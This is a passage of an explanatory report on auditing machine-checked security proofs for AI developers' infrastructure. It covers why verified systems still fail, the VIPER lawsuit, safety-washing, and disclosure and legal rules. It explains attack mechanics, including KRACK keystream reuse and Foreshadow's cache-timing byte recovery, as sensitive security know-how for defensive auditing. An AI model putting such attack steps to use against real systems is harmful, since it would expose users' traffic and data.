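The log should also include the specification's digest and the solver's version. Otherwise a developer could turn a failure into a pass by loosening the specification, and the log would contain only the pass. Each "no answer" result should have its own entry, and every override should have a name and a reason. The auditor can then compare the log with the cloud provider's change history to find any changes the developer left out.

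An auditor could ask a developer for verification records as precise as those mathematicians already keep. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), a large collection of computer-checked mathematics, ties its verification to one exact version of the files, dated September 18, 2026. The record covers a build, a replay in a second checker and an audit of dependencies, and confirms that all 2,299 recorded files matched the version the checker had examined. Line counts came from a version one day older, so the record lists them separately.

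A company can also prevent its proofs from falling behind its code. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if its formal model, proofs and tests are all up to date. If the company applied the same rule to the gateway, an outdated proof would block the release instead of being discovered in the next year's audit.

Certificates from trusted hardware can become invalid even if the developer changes nothing. When researchers find a flaw in a chip, its maker can revoke the affected version, and Imamura's certificates from that version then fail verification. The developer has to install the fix and repeat the build and the audit. Unless the build is reproducible, the new program may have a different fingerprint, so the developer also has to install it on every live machine.

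## Why do systems with correct proofs still fail?

Even if the auditor has rerun the gateway's proof and confirmed that the live machine runs the program the proof covers, the gateway could still let out more than its limits allow. The unverified code around it might pass it the wrong data, the specification might leave out something important, or the proof might rest on a false assumption. If the limits began as a written security rule, someone may also have mistranslated the rule into logic. Researchers have documented failures of all these kinds, and fairly simple checks would have caught many of them.

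### Unverified code around the verified part

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers read the code, tested it, and found 16 bugs.

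| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specification | 2 | The server could carry out a repeated request twice and still pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Verified protocol | 0 | None |

The protocol is the set of rules by which the servers agree on what to store. The researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs and found none. By contrast, users and developers of four unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year, including at least one in each system.

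Those 12 were about 2 percent of the 555 bugs in the researchers' sample from the unverified systems. About 70 percent of the 555 were in management tools or in how a single server stored its data. The unverified systems had many more features than the research prototypes, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. But the figures suggest that a proof can eliminate a serious kind of bug and still leave most of the bugs in a product.

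One of Verdi's bugs would be serious for the gateway. A Verdi server regularly saves a snapshot of its data and reads it back after a crash. If the operating system briefly failed to open the snapshot, for example because too many files were open, the server treated the snapshot as missing and continued without the data. If the gateway stored each customer's running total this way, a crash followed by such a failure could reset the totals to zero, and the verified code would then correctly enforce the limit on the wrong totals.

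To find such bugs, Fonseca and colleagues tested the connecting code separately from the verified code. Their software simulated lost and duplicated network packets, incomplete disk writes, and misleading errors from the operating system. With some further tests of the specifications and tools, it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An auditor could ask for similar tests of the gateway. A specialist could also read the connecting code in full, since the parts where the researchers found bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long.

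The bugs in the verification tools could have misled an auditor who reran a proof. IronFleet came with a prover that could not start because its supporting files were for a different kind of system. The build tool did not detect the prover's crash message, so it reported success. It would pass any program, even one that asserted something plainly false. An auditor can catch this in minutes by giving the tool a program it should reject.

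In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's behavior. They generated random programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the others probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

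Researchers found six bugs in the CompCert compiler that silently produced wrong programs, all in the unverified code that prepares the source for the verified stages. One of them made CompCert treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, which did not require a number used in some instructions to fit into 16 bits. CompCert therefore generated invalid instructions, but the assembler rejected them.

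After about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages, although they found bugs in the optimization stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to their bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end.

If a proof assumes a correct compiler, as AWS's isolation proof does, an auditor could ask whether anyone has tested the compiler by compiling the same programs with other compilers and comparing the results. If only one compiler is available, the tester can compare the results from different optimization settings.

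### What the WPA2 proof left out

The WPA2 protocol has protected most Wi-Fi connections. In 2005 researchers published a proof that its handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection, keeps the session key secret. Other researchers had proved the encryption method secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could read traffic anyway.

The handshake has four messages. After the third, the device installs the session key and starts numbering its encrypted packets from zero. The key and the packet number together produce a keystream, a string of bits that the device combines with the packet. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the device uses the same keystream *K* for packets *P*₁ and *P*₂, it sends:

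C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K

C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K

An attacker who can guess the first packet, P₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, can combine it with its encrypted form, C₁, to calculate the keystream *K* as C₁ ⊕ P₁. The attacker can then calculate the second packet as C₂ ⊕ *K*, where C₂ is its encrypted form. For example, if the first packet is 0110 and its encrypted form is 1101, the keystream is 1011. If the second encrypted packet is 1000, the original was 0011. The encryption is therefore secure only if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key.

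The attacker can block the fourth message so that the router, receiving no reply, sends the third message again. The device then reinstalls the same key, resets the packet number to zero, and reuses keystreams.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer, asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how the KRACK attack had gone unnoticed despite a formal proof. Vanhoef (2017) explained in a conference talk that the handshake and the encryption had separate proofs, but there was no proof for the two combined. According to another version of the slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the proofs also did not model retransmission.

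The session key from the handshake stayed secret throughout the attack, as proved. This was true even on some Linux and Android devices, where a repeated third message made the device stop using that key and install one consisting entirely of zeros.

The first fixes were also incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, got around the official fix by combining the handshake with messages from Wi-Fi's sleep mode. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then modeled the handshakes, retransmission, sleep mode and encryption together, and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. Their model reproduced the known attacks when it included no fixes, and they proved that the keys stay secret when some of the later fixes are added.

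An auditor can use the same approach to test a specification. The developer removes a safeguard and reruns the proof, which should then fail. If it still succeeds, the proof never depended on the safeguard. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server no longer ignored repeated requests, and the program still passed because the specification did not require each request to take effect only once. IronFleet's developers said they knew about this and did not consider it part of the guarantee. For the gateway, the developer could switch off the limit on each customer's total and see whether the proof fails.

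Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger's proof covers WPA2's design, not the software in any particular router. Antithesis, which sells testing services, describes the same limitation for Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*. A programmer can write faulty code from a verified design, so an auditor should ask whether the gateway's proof covers its design or its code.

### Assumptions that turn out to be false

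A proof that each guest's memory tables lead only to its own data assumes that the processor follows the tables. In August 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, also called L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw that broke this assumption in many Intel processors. Like Arm's processors, these rely on a second stage of address translation to keep guests apart.

A malicious guest could mark an entry in its own first-stage table as missing. The processor should have stopped there. To save time, however, it carried on provisionally, treated the address in the entry as a physical one, and skipped the second stage. If another guest's data at that address was in the core's fastest cache, the processor read it. It soon discarded the result, but the attacker could still recover each byte:

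1. Before the processor discards the byte, the attacker's program uses its value to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory, and reads from that place.
2. The processor copies the contents of that place into its cache.
3. The program times a read from each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the byte.

The tables were correct throughout the attack, so a proof about them would have remained correct too. An auditor could not realistically have found the flaw before it was discovered, but could have asked whether guests ever share a processor core, since sharing one made the attack easier. Now that the flaw is public, the auditor can check the server's processor model and firmware against the manufacturer's list of known flaws.

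Cryptographic proofs also depend on assumptions. Many show that nobody can feasibly break a system if a particular mathematical problem is hard. If the problem turns out to be easier than expected, the proof is still valid but no longer shows that the system is secure.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the NIST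 standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

An auditor can't tell from this which proofs are affected. NIST's post-quantum standards cover methods for agreeing on keys and signing data, so the weaknesses are probably in older methods for those tasks. Remote attestation and the approval of code for AI chips both depend on digital signatures. If someone could forge them, a machine running other software could pass as running the verified gateway.

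Newer methods carry risks too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not protecting any production systems.

A proof that every key has 256 bits would not reveal either problem, because it covers only the key's length and not the algorithm's strength. The auditor should ask for a list of the algorithms that each security claim depends on, and a replacement date for any that the government advises against. The developer can usually replace a signature method without redoing the proof of the gateway's limits.

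### From a written rule to a formula

Most controls are first written as sentences, which must be translated into formulas before a solver can use them. The translation can change a rule's meaning even if every later step is correct. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green writes that machine-checked proofs are highly sensitive to how people word the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes human experts.

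Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, a study from AWS, give an example from API Gateway, a service that receives requests for customers' programs. The rule is that all methods in a deployed gateway must have logging enabled, where a method is a type of request the gateway accepts. Let *M* mean that the gateway has at least one configured method, and *L* that every configured method has logging. A language model wrote ten candidate formulas for the rule, which included these two readings:

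- Strict: M and L
- Loose: if M, then L

The two readings differ only for a gateway with no configured methods, which fails under the strict reading and passes under the loose one. AWS treats such a gateway as a violation, so the strict reading is correct. Four of the ten formulas matched the loose reading and three matched the strict one, so choosing the most common reading would have given the wrong result.

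The same mistake could easily occur in a rule about model weights. "Every bucket that holds weights must log access" might become:

For every bucket *b*: if HoldsWeights(*b*), then Logged(*b*)

If a rule requires certain buckets to keep logs, and the solver identifies those buckets by a label that nobody has applied, the formula is true even if no bucket logs anything. An auditor can catch this by asking how many buckets the rule applied to. If it applied to none, the pass is not evidence that any bucket keeps logs.

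Acar and Goldweber propose a method for choosing a safer formula:

1. A language model writes several formulas for the rule.
2. A solver groups the ones that mean the same thing and works out which groups are stricter than others.
3. A search starts with the strictest formulas and considers looser ones. At each step, the solver identifies the extra cases the looser formula would allow.
4. The language model judges whether those cases still satisfy the written rule. The search moves to the looser formula only if a majority of repeated answers say yes.

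If the model wrongly answers no, the final formula may be stricter than necessary, which is inconvenient but safe. Only a wrong yes can let a violation through. A stricter formula suits a rule that a company enforces. If the company is relying on someone else's promise, the safe formula is one no stronger than the promise, and a second search looks for it.

The method was tested on 64 security rules for AWS services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas meant the same thing. An expert judged the selections for the remaining 20 after deploying examples on AWS to see which configurations each rule allowed.

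| How the formula was chosen | Matched the expert's | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | None chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Model judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Acar and Goldweber's search | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth methods used the same model, so the improvement came from asking it narrower questions. But 20 cases is a small sample. Even if the method failed 14 percent of the time, it would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 20 without a failure.

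A larger test on 152 statements found at least three unsafe selections. There may be more, because people checked only the selections that a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged as suspicious. The same model also wrote the formulas and judged the steps, so it could have repeated one misreading at every stage.

The researchers checked their theorems in Lean, but the safety theorem assumes that the model's yes answers are correct. They acknowledge that no proof can show that a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence. Their method can at least describe the disputed cases, such as "no methods configured". An auditor who can't read the formulas could ask for these cases in plain English and decide whether each should pass.

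### Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock, combine translation and proof to compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. AWS has marketed them as provable assurance, including for companies in regulated industries.

The customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules, which the customer can review and edit. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or does neither. If the translations disagree too much, the product reports ambiguity instead.

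Imagine a policy that lets employees approve exports of model weights once they have passed enhanced vetting. The rule becomes:

MayApprove = Employee and Vetted

A user asks a chatbot, "Dana is a contractor here and has passed enhanced vetting. Can Dana approve an export?" The chatbot says yes. If the translation sets "Employee" to true because Dana works at the company, the solver finds that the answer follows from the policy. If it sets "Employee" to false, the solver finds a contradiction. Both deductions are correct, but only one translation matches the policy's intended meaning.

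When AWS made the checks generally available in August 2025, it advertised verification accuracy of up to 99 percent. A correct deduction from given premises has no error rate, so the remaining errors probably come mainly from translation, which means "provable" describes the solver's step much better than the whole product.

A positive result shows only that the chatbot's answer agrees with the translated policy, not that Dana passed vetting or that the export system enforces the policy. An auditor who wants to rely on the checks should compare the extracted rules with the original document, ask test questions about borderline cases such as contractors, and treat an ambiguous result as no evidence.

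### How often was the theorem false?

None of these failures showed that a published theorem was false. The researchers found no bugs in the verified software's protocols or in CompCert's verified optimization stages. The WPA2 session key stayed secret during the attack. Foreshadow and the new cryptographic weaknesses undermined the proofs' assumptions, and the translation errors produced formulas that did not match the original rules.

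Systems with correct proofs sometimes lacked the property their users expected. Chapar's proof of consistency assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so on a real network a client could see the effect of a change without the change itself. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes.

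These cases can't provide a failure rate for proofs in general, since most were included because something went wrong. Solvers also make mistakes, as Philipp found, so an auditor should still rerun the proof with a reliable checker. Once the proof has passed, the auditor's time is probably better spent on the connecting code, the specification and the assumptions, which are more likely to contain the fault than the proof's logic. For the gateway, the auditor would probably learn more by crashing the program and checking whether it retains each customer's total than by reviewing the proof again.

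## What would stop proof claims from becoming safety-washing?

The way a company describes a proof can also lead people to expect too much of it. In January 1991 a small British firm took the Ministry of Defence to court over VIPER, a microprocessor that its designers and sellers had described as mathematically proved.

### The VIPER dispute

Three engineers at a Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER in the 1980s for systems in which a computer fault could kill people. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, gives the main account of what followed. The engineers wanted to prove that the chip's circuit design did what its specification required. A direct proof was out of reach, so they described the chip at four levels and tried to link them:

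- **Top level:** what each instruction should do
- **Major-state machine:** the steps in carrying out an instruction
- **Block model:** the chip's main components and what each one does
- **Gate level:** the detailed circuit design

NASA later commissioned a review of the results. That review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), found four attempts to link the levels, one of which had produced a complete proof.

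| Levels linked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major-state machine | Proof by hand, in three weeks | Invalid, because the description of the major-state machine contained errors |
| Top level and major-state machine | Machine-checked proof of over a million steps, in six months | Complete |
| Top level and block model | Machine-checked proof of over 7 million steps | Unfinished |
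| Block model and gate level | Simulation with over 6,000 test patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

The complete proof, by Avra Cohn at Cambridge University, gave very little assurance about the chip. The designers had created the major-state machine as an intermediate model for proofs, and nobody ever proved that the circuit implemented it. Even a complete chain of proofs would have left out some safety features, such as halting when the memory fails to respond, because the top-level specification did not include them.

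Buyers heard much simpler claims about VIPER than its designers made in their main paper, which made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. Brock and Hunt quote a 1988 advertisement for "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, and New Scientist called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". Cohn worried about the marketing and warned that the language of proof could give a false sense of security.

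Charter Technologies, the firm that sued, had licensed VIPER technology from the ministry. It alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case, and Charter went into liquidation before the court could hear it, so no judge decided whether VIPER's designers had proved what they claimed.

Not all of the evidence favored Charter. Nobody had found a bug in the VIPER chips, and they were too simple and slow for many uses, which could explain their poor sales without any dispute about proofs. Charter's own managing director, Digby Dyke, wrote the 1988 advertisement, so the firm had helped, probably in good faith, to spread the claim it complained was misleading.

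### True sentences, false impression

Safety-washing means making a system appear safer than the evidence shows. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how good it is for the environment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the term to AI safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general capabilities. A developer could use such a benchmark to present general capability gains as progress in safety.

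Safety-washing can happen without false statements, so correcting errors is not enough to prevent it. In 1988 Charter could truthfully have advertised that "a machine-checked proof of over a million steps supports VIPER's specification". Most buyers would have taken this to be about the chip, but it was about two abstract descriptions of the chip. The actual advertisement went further and was false by Brock and Hunt's standard.

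Safety-washing can happen without anyone intending it. An engineer might write a careful paragraph, a marketing department might cut it to a sentence, and a customer might repeat that sentence without the word "partly". Safeguards therefore work best if they apply to what a company publishes, whatever its motives.

### What belongs beside the word "proved"

The simplest way to mislead is to describe a narrow property in broad terms. AWS's public statements about how much of the Nitro Isolation Engine it has proved have varied, and one of Wilson's 2026 slides contains two more examples. It describes the engine's whitepaper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", although AWS offers the engine only on its Graviton5 servers. Its heading is "Independent Validation of Our Claims", but three of the four items listed are AWS's own whitepapers and terms of service. Wilson also warns on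 the slide that claims without assurance are "veneer security", which describes the risk well.

A company that uses a word such as "proved", "provable" or "mathematically verified" should have to put a short standard statement beside it. For VIPER in early 1988, the statement might have looked like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property | The major-state machine carries out each instruction as the top-level specification requires |
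| Coverage | The two most abstract of four levels, with no complete proof about the circuit |
| Assumptions | Nobody resets the chip, the memory always responds, and the proof assistant works correctly |
| Version | Cohn's corrected version of the designers' specifications |
| Date | January 1987 |

A buyer could read this in under a minute and see that the proof does not cover the circuit. On a product page, one sentence may be enough. For example, AWS could write that it has "proved isolation for creating, running and removing virtual machines on Graviton5 servers, assuming a correct compiler and processor (June 2026)".

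The statement should also name the method, because people disagree about what counts as a proof. After the VIPER lawsuit ended, Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, argued that if only machine-checked derivations counted, most of mathematics would be unproven. That is a fair point about mathematics, where people can read one another's arguments and object to them, but someone buying a chip usually can't do that. A buyer who reads "simulation with 6,000 test patterns" knows what the designers did without having to settle what "proof" means.

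The date on a proof claim matters because the claim can become false while the web page stating it stays the same. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For a proof about access to model weights, a change to the policy or the discovery of a flaw in the solver would be enough to make the finding lapse.

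### Who chooses the properties

Suppose an AI developer's engineers try to prove 40 properties of their systems and succeed with 31. The company then announces that "all 31 verified security properties hold". The nine they couldn't prove might include the only one a thief would care about, such as a limit on who can take on the role that reads the weights.

The security standard or the auditor should set the properties to be proved before the developer runs any checks. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to be able to define their own criteria rather than just confirm the ones a company has picked. If the developer has a good reason to object to the wording of a property, for example because it would forbid backups the company needs, the auditor can change it but should keep a record of both versions and the reason.

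Leaving the choice to a standard works only if the standard is good. *How to Hack Compliance*, by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, describes a study of three US standards for protecting taxpayer records, payment cards and the power grid. The researchers assumed that an organization followed every rule to the letter, then looked for security problems that would remain. The problems included rules that would themselves expose data, rules that nobody could enforce, missing steps and ambiguous wording. Ambiguity is especially troublesome for proof claims because it lets a developer choose whichever formula its system already satisfies.

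A developer can also make a property easier to prove by narrowing its scope. Stevens and colleagues cite organizations that rearranged their networks and teams to limit how much an auditor would examine. A standard for model weights should therefore specify the scope as well as the property. A requirement covering "every copy of the weights" is much harder to satisfy than one covering only "the production weight store", which a developer could meet by moving its riskiest copies elsewhere.

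### Reporting what did not pass

Even with the properties fixed, a company can report only the favorable results, which is the problem Imamura raised with audit certificates. An honest report would also list three kinds of unfavorable result:

- **Failed checks**, in which the tool found a violation or could not complete the proof
- **Suppressed checks**, in which someone overrode a warning or switched off the tool
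- **Unattempted checks**, in which part of the system falls within the claim but nobody tried to prove anything about it

Under such a rule, VIPER's sellers would have had to publish something like the table of four attempts.

A list of unattempted checks needs a limit, since there is no end to what a company has not proved. The company's claim can set that limit. If a cloud provider claims that no virtual machine can read another's memory, the list should include every operation that can change who has access to memory, but it need not include the billing system.

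Readers also have to interpret failures sensibly. A solver that blocked 30 faulty policy changes in a year before they took effect is good evidence that the check works. If it blocked none in thousands of changes, the engineers may be very careful, or someone may have switched the check off. Readers should worry instead about how many violations reached the live system and how long they lasted there.

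### Tests that should continue

A company with an impressive proof may decide that it can spend less on other kinds of security. Conventional audits already carry this risk. Stevens and colleagues report that auditors certified Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013, and that the retailer suffered a massive data breach that November. They also describe organizations that tidy up before each audit and neglect security until the next one.

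A reasonable rule would let a proof replace the manual check of the same property and nothing else. A report that relies on a proof should also give the date, scope and main findings of the latest penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Those experts will learn most by attacking the proof's assumptions. For a proof about who can read the weights, they could try to steal a researcher's credentials, slip malicious code into a training job, or find a copy that nobody recorded.

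A separate review should cover why each insider with access needs it, how the company vets these people, and whether anyone would notice if one of them copied the weights.

VIPER's designers set a good example, whatever one thinks of the marketing. In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's review, the project leader, John Kershaw, wrote that the team had put almost as much effort into guarding against hardware breakdown as into getting the design right. They built in error detection, allowed chips to run in pairs that check each other, and sponsored a second, independent circuit design.

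### Who reads the proof, and who pays

An auditor who can't read a proof may repeat the client's description of it. American attestation standards already allow the auditor to bring in a specialist, and this should be compulsory for a proof about isolation software. The specialist should sign a statement that the theorem supports the claim in the report, because that is harder to check than whether the proof assistant accepted the theorem.

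Specialists with no stake in the result are hard to find. Brock and Hunt worked for Computational Logic, a Texas company developing its own verified microprocessor, and their review compares VIPER with it throughout, mostly to VIPER's disadvantage. A reader could reasonably have suspected bias. But Cohn had reached a similar conclusion while working on VIPER under a contract from the ministry's laboratory, and Kershaw conceded the main gaps. The finding is much more convincing than either review alone because people with opposing interests agreed on it.

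Fees are a further problem, because a company that dislikes an auditor's questions can hire another auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Auditors must disclose their financial ties to the company.
- Standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction, must first wait for a set period.
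- An outside body inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, much as a US oversight board does for auditors of listed companies.

They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure alone does not remove the pressure, since an auditor that gets half its income from one client still needs to keep that client after disclosing it. The VIPER review avoided the problem because NASA, a possible user of such chips, commissioned it. A government or an insurer could likewise commission audits of AI developers.

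### The same result, written twice

The developer with two roles and 340 people makes a good test of these rules. Here is a paragraph that its audit report might contain:

> The company has used automated reasoning to prove mathematically that only two authorized roles can read its main model weight store. The proof covers every possible request, unlike a traditional audit sample. All current access policies pass. We reran the proof independently and got the same result.

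Every sentence could be true. A reader would probably still conclude that a handful of trusted people can reach the weights, that this was so all year, and that the store holds the only copy. An honest version might be:

> Management claims that from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026, only the training and serving roles could read files in its main weight store, which is one storage bucket. We set the wording of this property before our examination began. We obtained all 61 versions of the relevant access policies from the cloud provider and checked each with two solvers. Neither found a request that would break the rule. On March 9, the company used one version for 6 hours and 15 minutes without checking it first, but that version passed our later check. The company's own checks blocked four other changes before they took effect. During the year, 340 people could take on one of the two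 roles, and our result does not cover what they could do with the weights. It also does not cover two copies of the weights that we found outside this bucket. The result depends on the cloud provider applying access policies as the solvers interpret them. We report separately on our penetration test and our review of insider risks.

The honest version is more than three times as long, and many readers will look only at the report's summary. The summary should therefore include the 340 people and the two other copies, the facts most likely to change a reader's mind. If the company quotes the result on its website, it should include the same facts there.

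The honest paragraph also makes the auditor's work look better because, unlike the misleading version, it shows that the auditor checked every version of the policies, found copies that the claim left out, and closed a gap in the company's records.

### When the evidence is false

These safeguards assume that somebody does the work. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of helping hundreds of customers get audit reports without that work being done. In *Delve*, the group alleges that the company faked evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms then approved (DeepDelver, 2026). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group says that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

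Delve disputes these allegations. Its chief executive said the posts mixed fabricated claims with "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context, The Tech (2026) reported in April. Workplace Privacy Report described the dispute as unresolved.

In a similar case involving FedRAMP, the US Justice Department charged a former manager at a government contractor in December 2025 with misleading federal agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its faults from the outside assessors. Those charges were also only allegations.

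Machine-checked proofs would make some evidence harder to fake, because a fake proof fails when someone reruns it, while a fake screenshot can look exactly like a real one. But an audit firm willing to sign a report without reading the evidence would also sign one falsely stating that it had rerun the proof. The protection therefore depends on a rerun by someone other than the company, its software vendor or the auditor who wants to keep the client.

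### What the law can reach

US law can punish misleading security claims even if they are literally true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" while holding keys that could unlock customers' meetings and using weaker encryption than it had promised. Under the settlement, Zoom had to set up a security program with regular outside assessments but paid no fine.

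Companies that sell to the government face larger penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules. An employee who knows that part of a system described as "proved" is unproved would have a strong reason to report it.

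The FTC has begun to investigate AI developers' claims about safety. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Neither inquiry is a finding that a company misled anyone, and neither is known to concern formal proofs.

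On November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over the AI chatbot Grok. The states accuse the companies of telling users that Grok was safe and its safeguards effective while it produced sexualized images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment. If courts accept that approach, a company could be liable for what it left out of a true statement about a proof.

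Consumer law is poorly suited to claims about model weights. Someone choosing a chatbot may not care how the developer protects its weights, so a misleading claim might not affect the purchase. Government buyers and investors have more reason to care. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors, partly through a security statement on its website. A judge let the claim about that statement continue in 2024 but dismissed most of the rest of the case, treating some of the company's more general boasts about security as too vague to mislead investors. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025.

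Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, as Charter found. They are more useful as a threat behind clear disclosure rules than as a substitute for them. If a standard required companies to state a proof's coverage, a court would only have to decide whether the statement was accurate, not what "proof" means.

### Would companies stop proving things?

Heavy disclosure rules could discourage companies from using proofs. A company that relies on conventional testing can say only that its controls are "effective". If a company with a proof has to publish its assumptions, failures and gaps, it may look worse even though its evidence is better. US securities law already gives companies a reason to say less. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a misleading half-truth can support a claim under the main securities fraud rule, but silence alone cannot. So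 a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to run no proofs, or at least never to mention them.

The time needed to comply could matter too. If the type checker saves an AWS team about four hours a year on one control, a disclosure statement that takes five hours a year to prepare would more than cancel the saving. Software could fill in the version, date and results from records the company needs anyway, and an engineer could write the assumptions once and update them only when they change. If a rule required a new 20-page report for every proof, teams would probably stop using small, useful checks like this one.

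The history gives the objection limited support. High-level Common Criteria certificates, which require proofs and extensive paperwork, are rare. But the proofs were very expensive for most of that period, so it is hard to say how much the paperwork contributed to their rarity. The VIPER case suggests that criticism need not put people off. In the foreword to Brock and Hunt's critical review, Kershaw accepted that more remained to be done and wrote that the laboratory was sponsoring research on deriving a circuit from its specification in steps that preserve correctness. In April 1991, three months after Charter took legal action, the ministry issued an interim standard that called for formal proof in its most safety-critical software.

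AWS has also published unusually detailed lists of what its isolation proofs cover, though no rule required it to, and it plans to extend the proofs. It may be an exception, since it uses its reputation for automated reasoning to market its services. A developer that gains less publicity from proofs might be easier to discourage.

Requiring companies to report failures creates the most troubling incentive, because a company can report fewer failures by running fewer checks. The duty to list unattempted checks partly offsets this. It would also help if companies published only the number of changes the tool blocked in time and gave the details to the auditor in confidence. That would also keep a list of weak points away from thieves.

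Most of the remaining unfairness disappears if disclosure rules depend on how a company uses a proof. An engineer who runs a solver to catch mistakes should not have to disclose anything. The duty to disclose would begin when the company advertises the result or asks an auditor to accept it in place of other work. Companies that rely on sampling should have a comparable duty to state how many items the auditor examined and how many there were in total. Readers could then compare "25 of 10,000 folders" with "all 10,000 folders, under these assumptions", which would give companies a good reason to do the proof.
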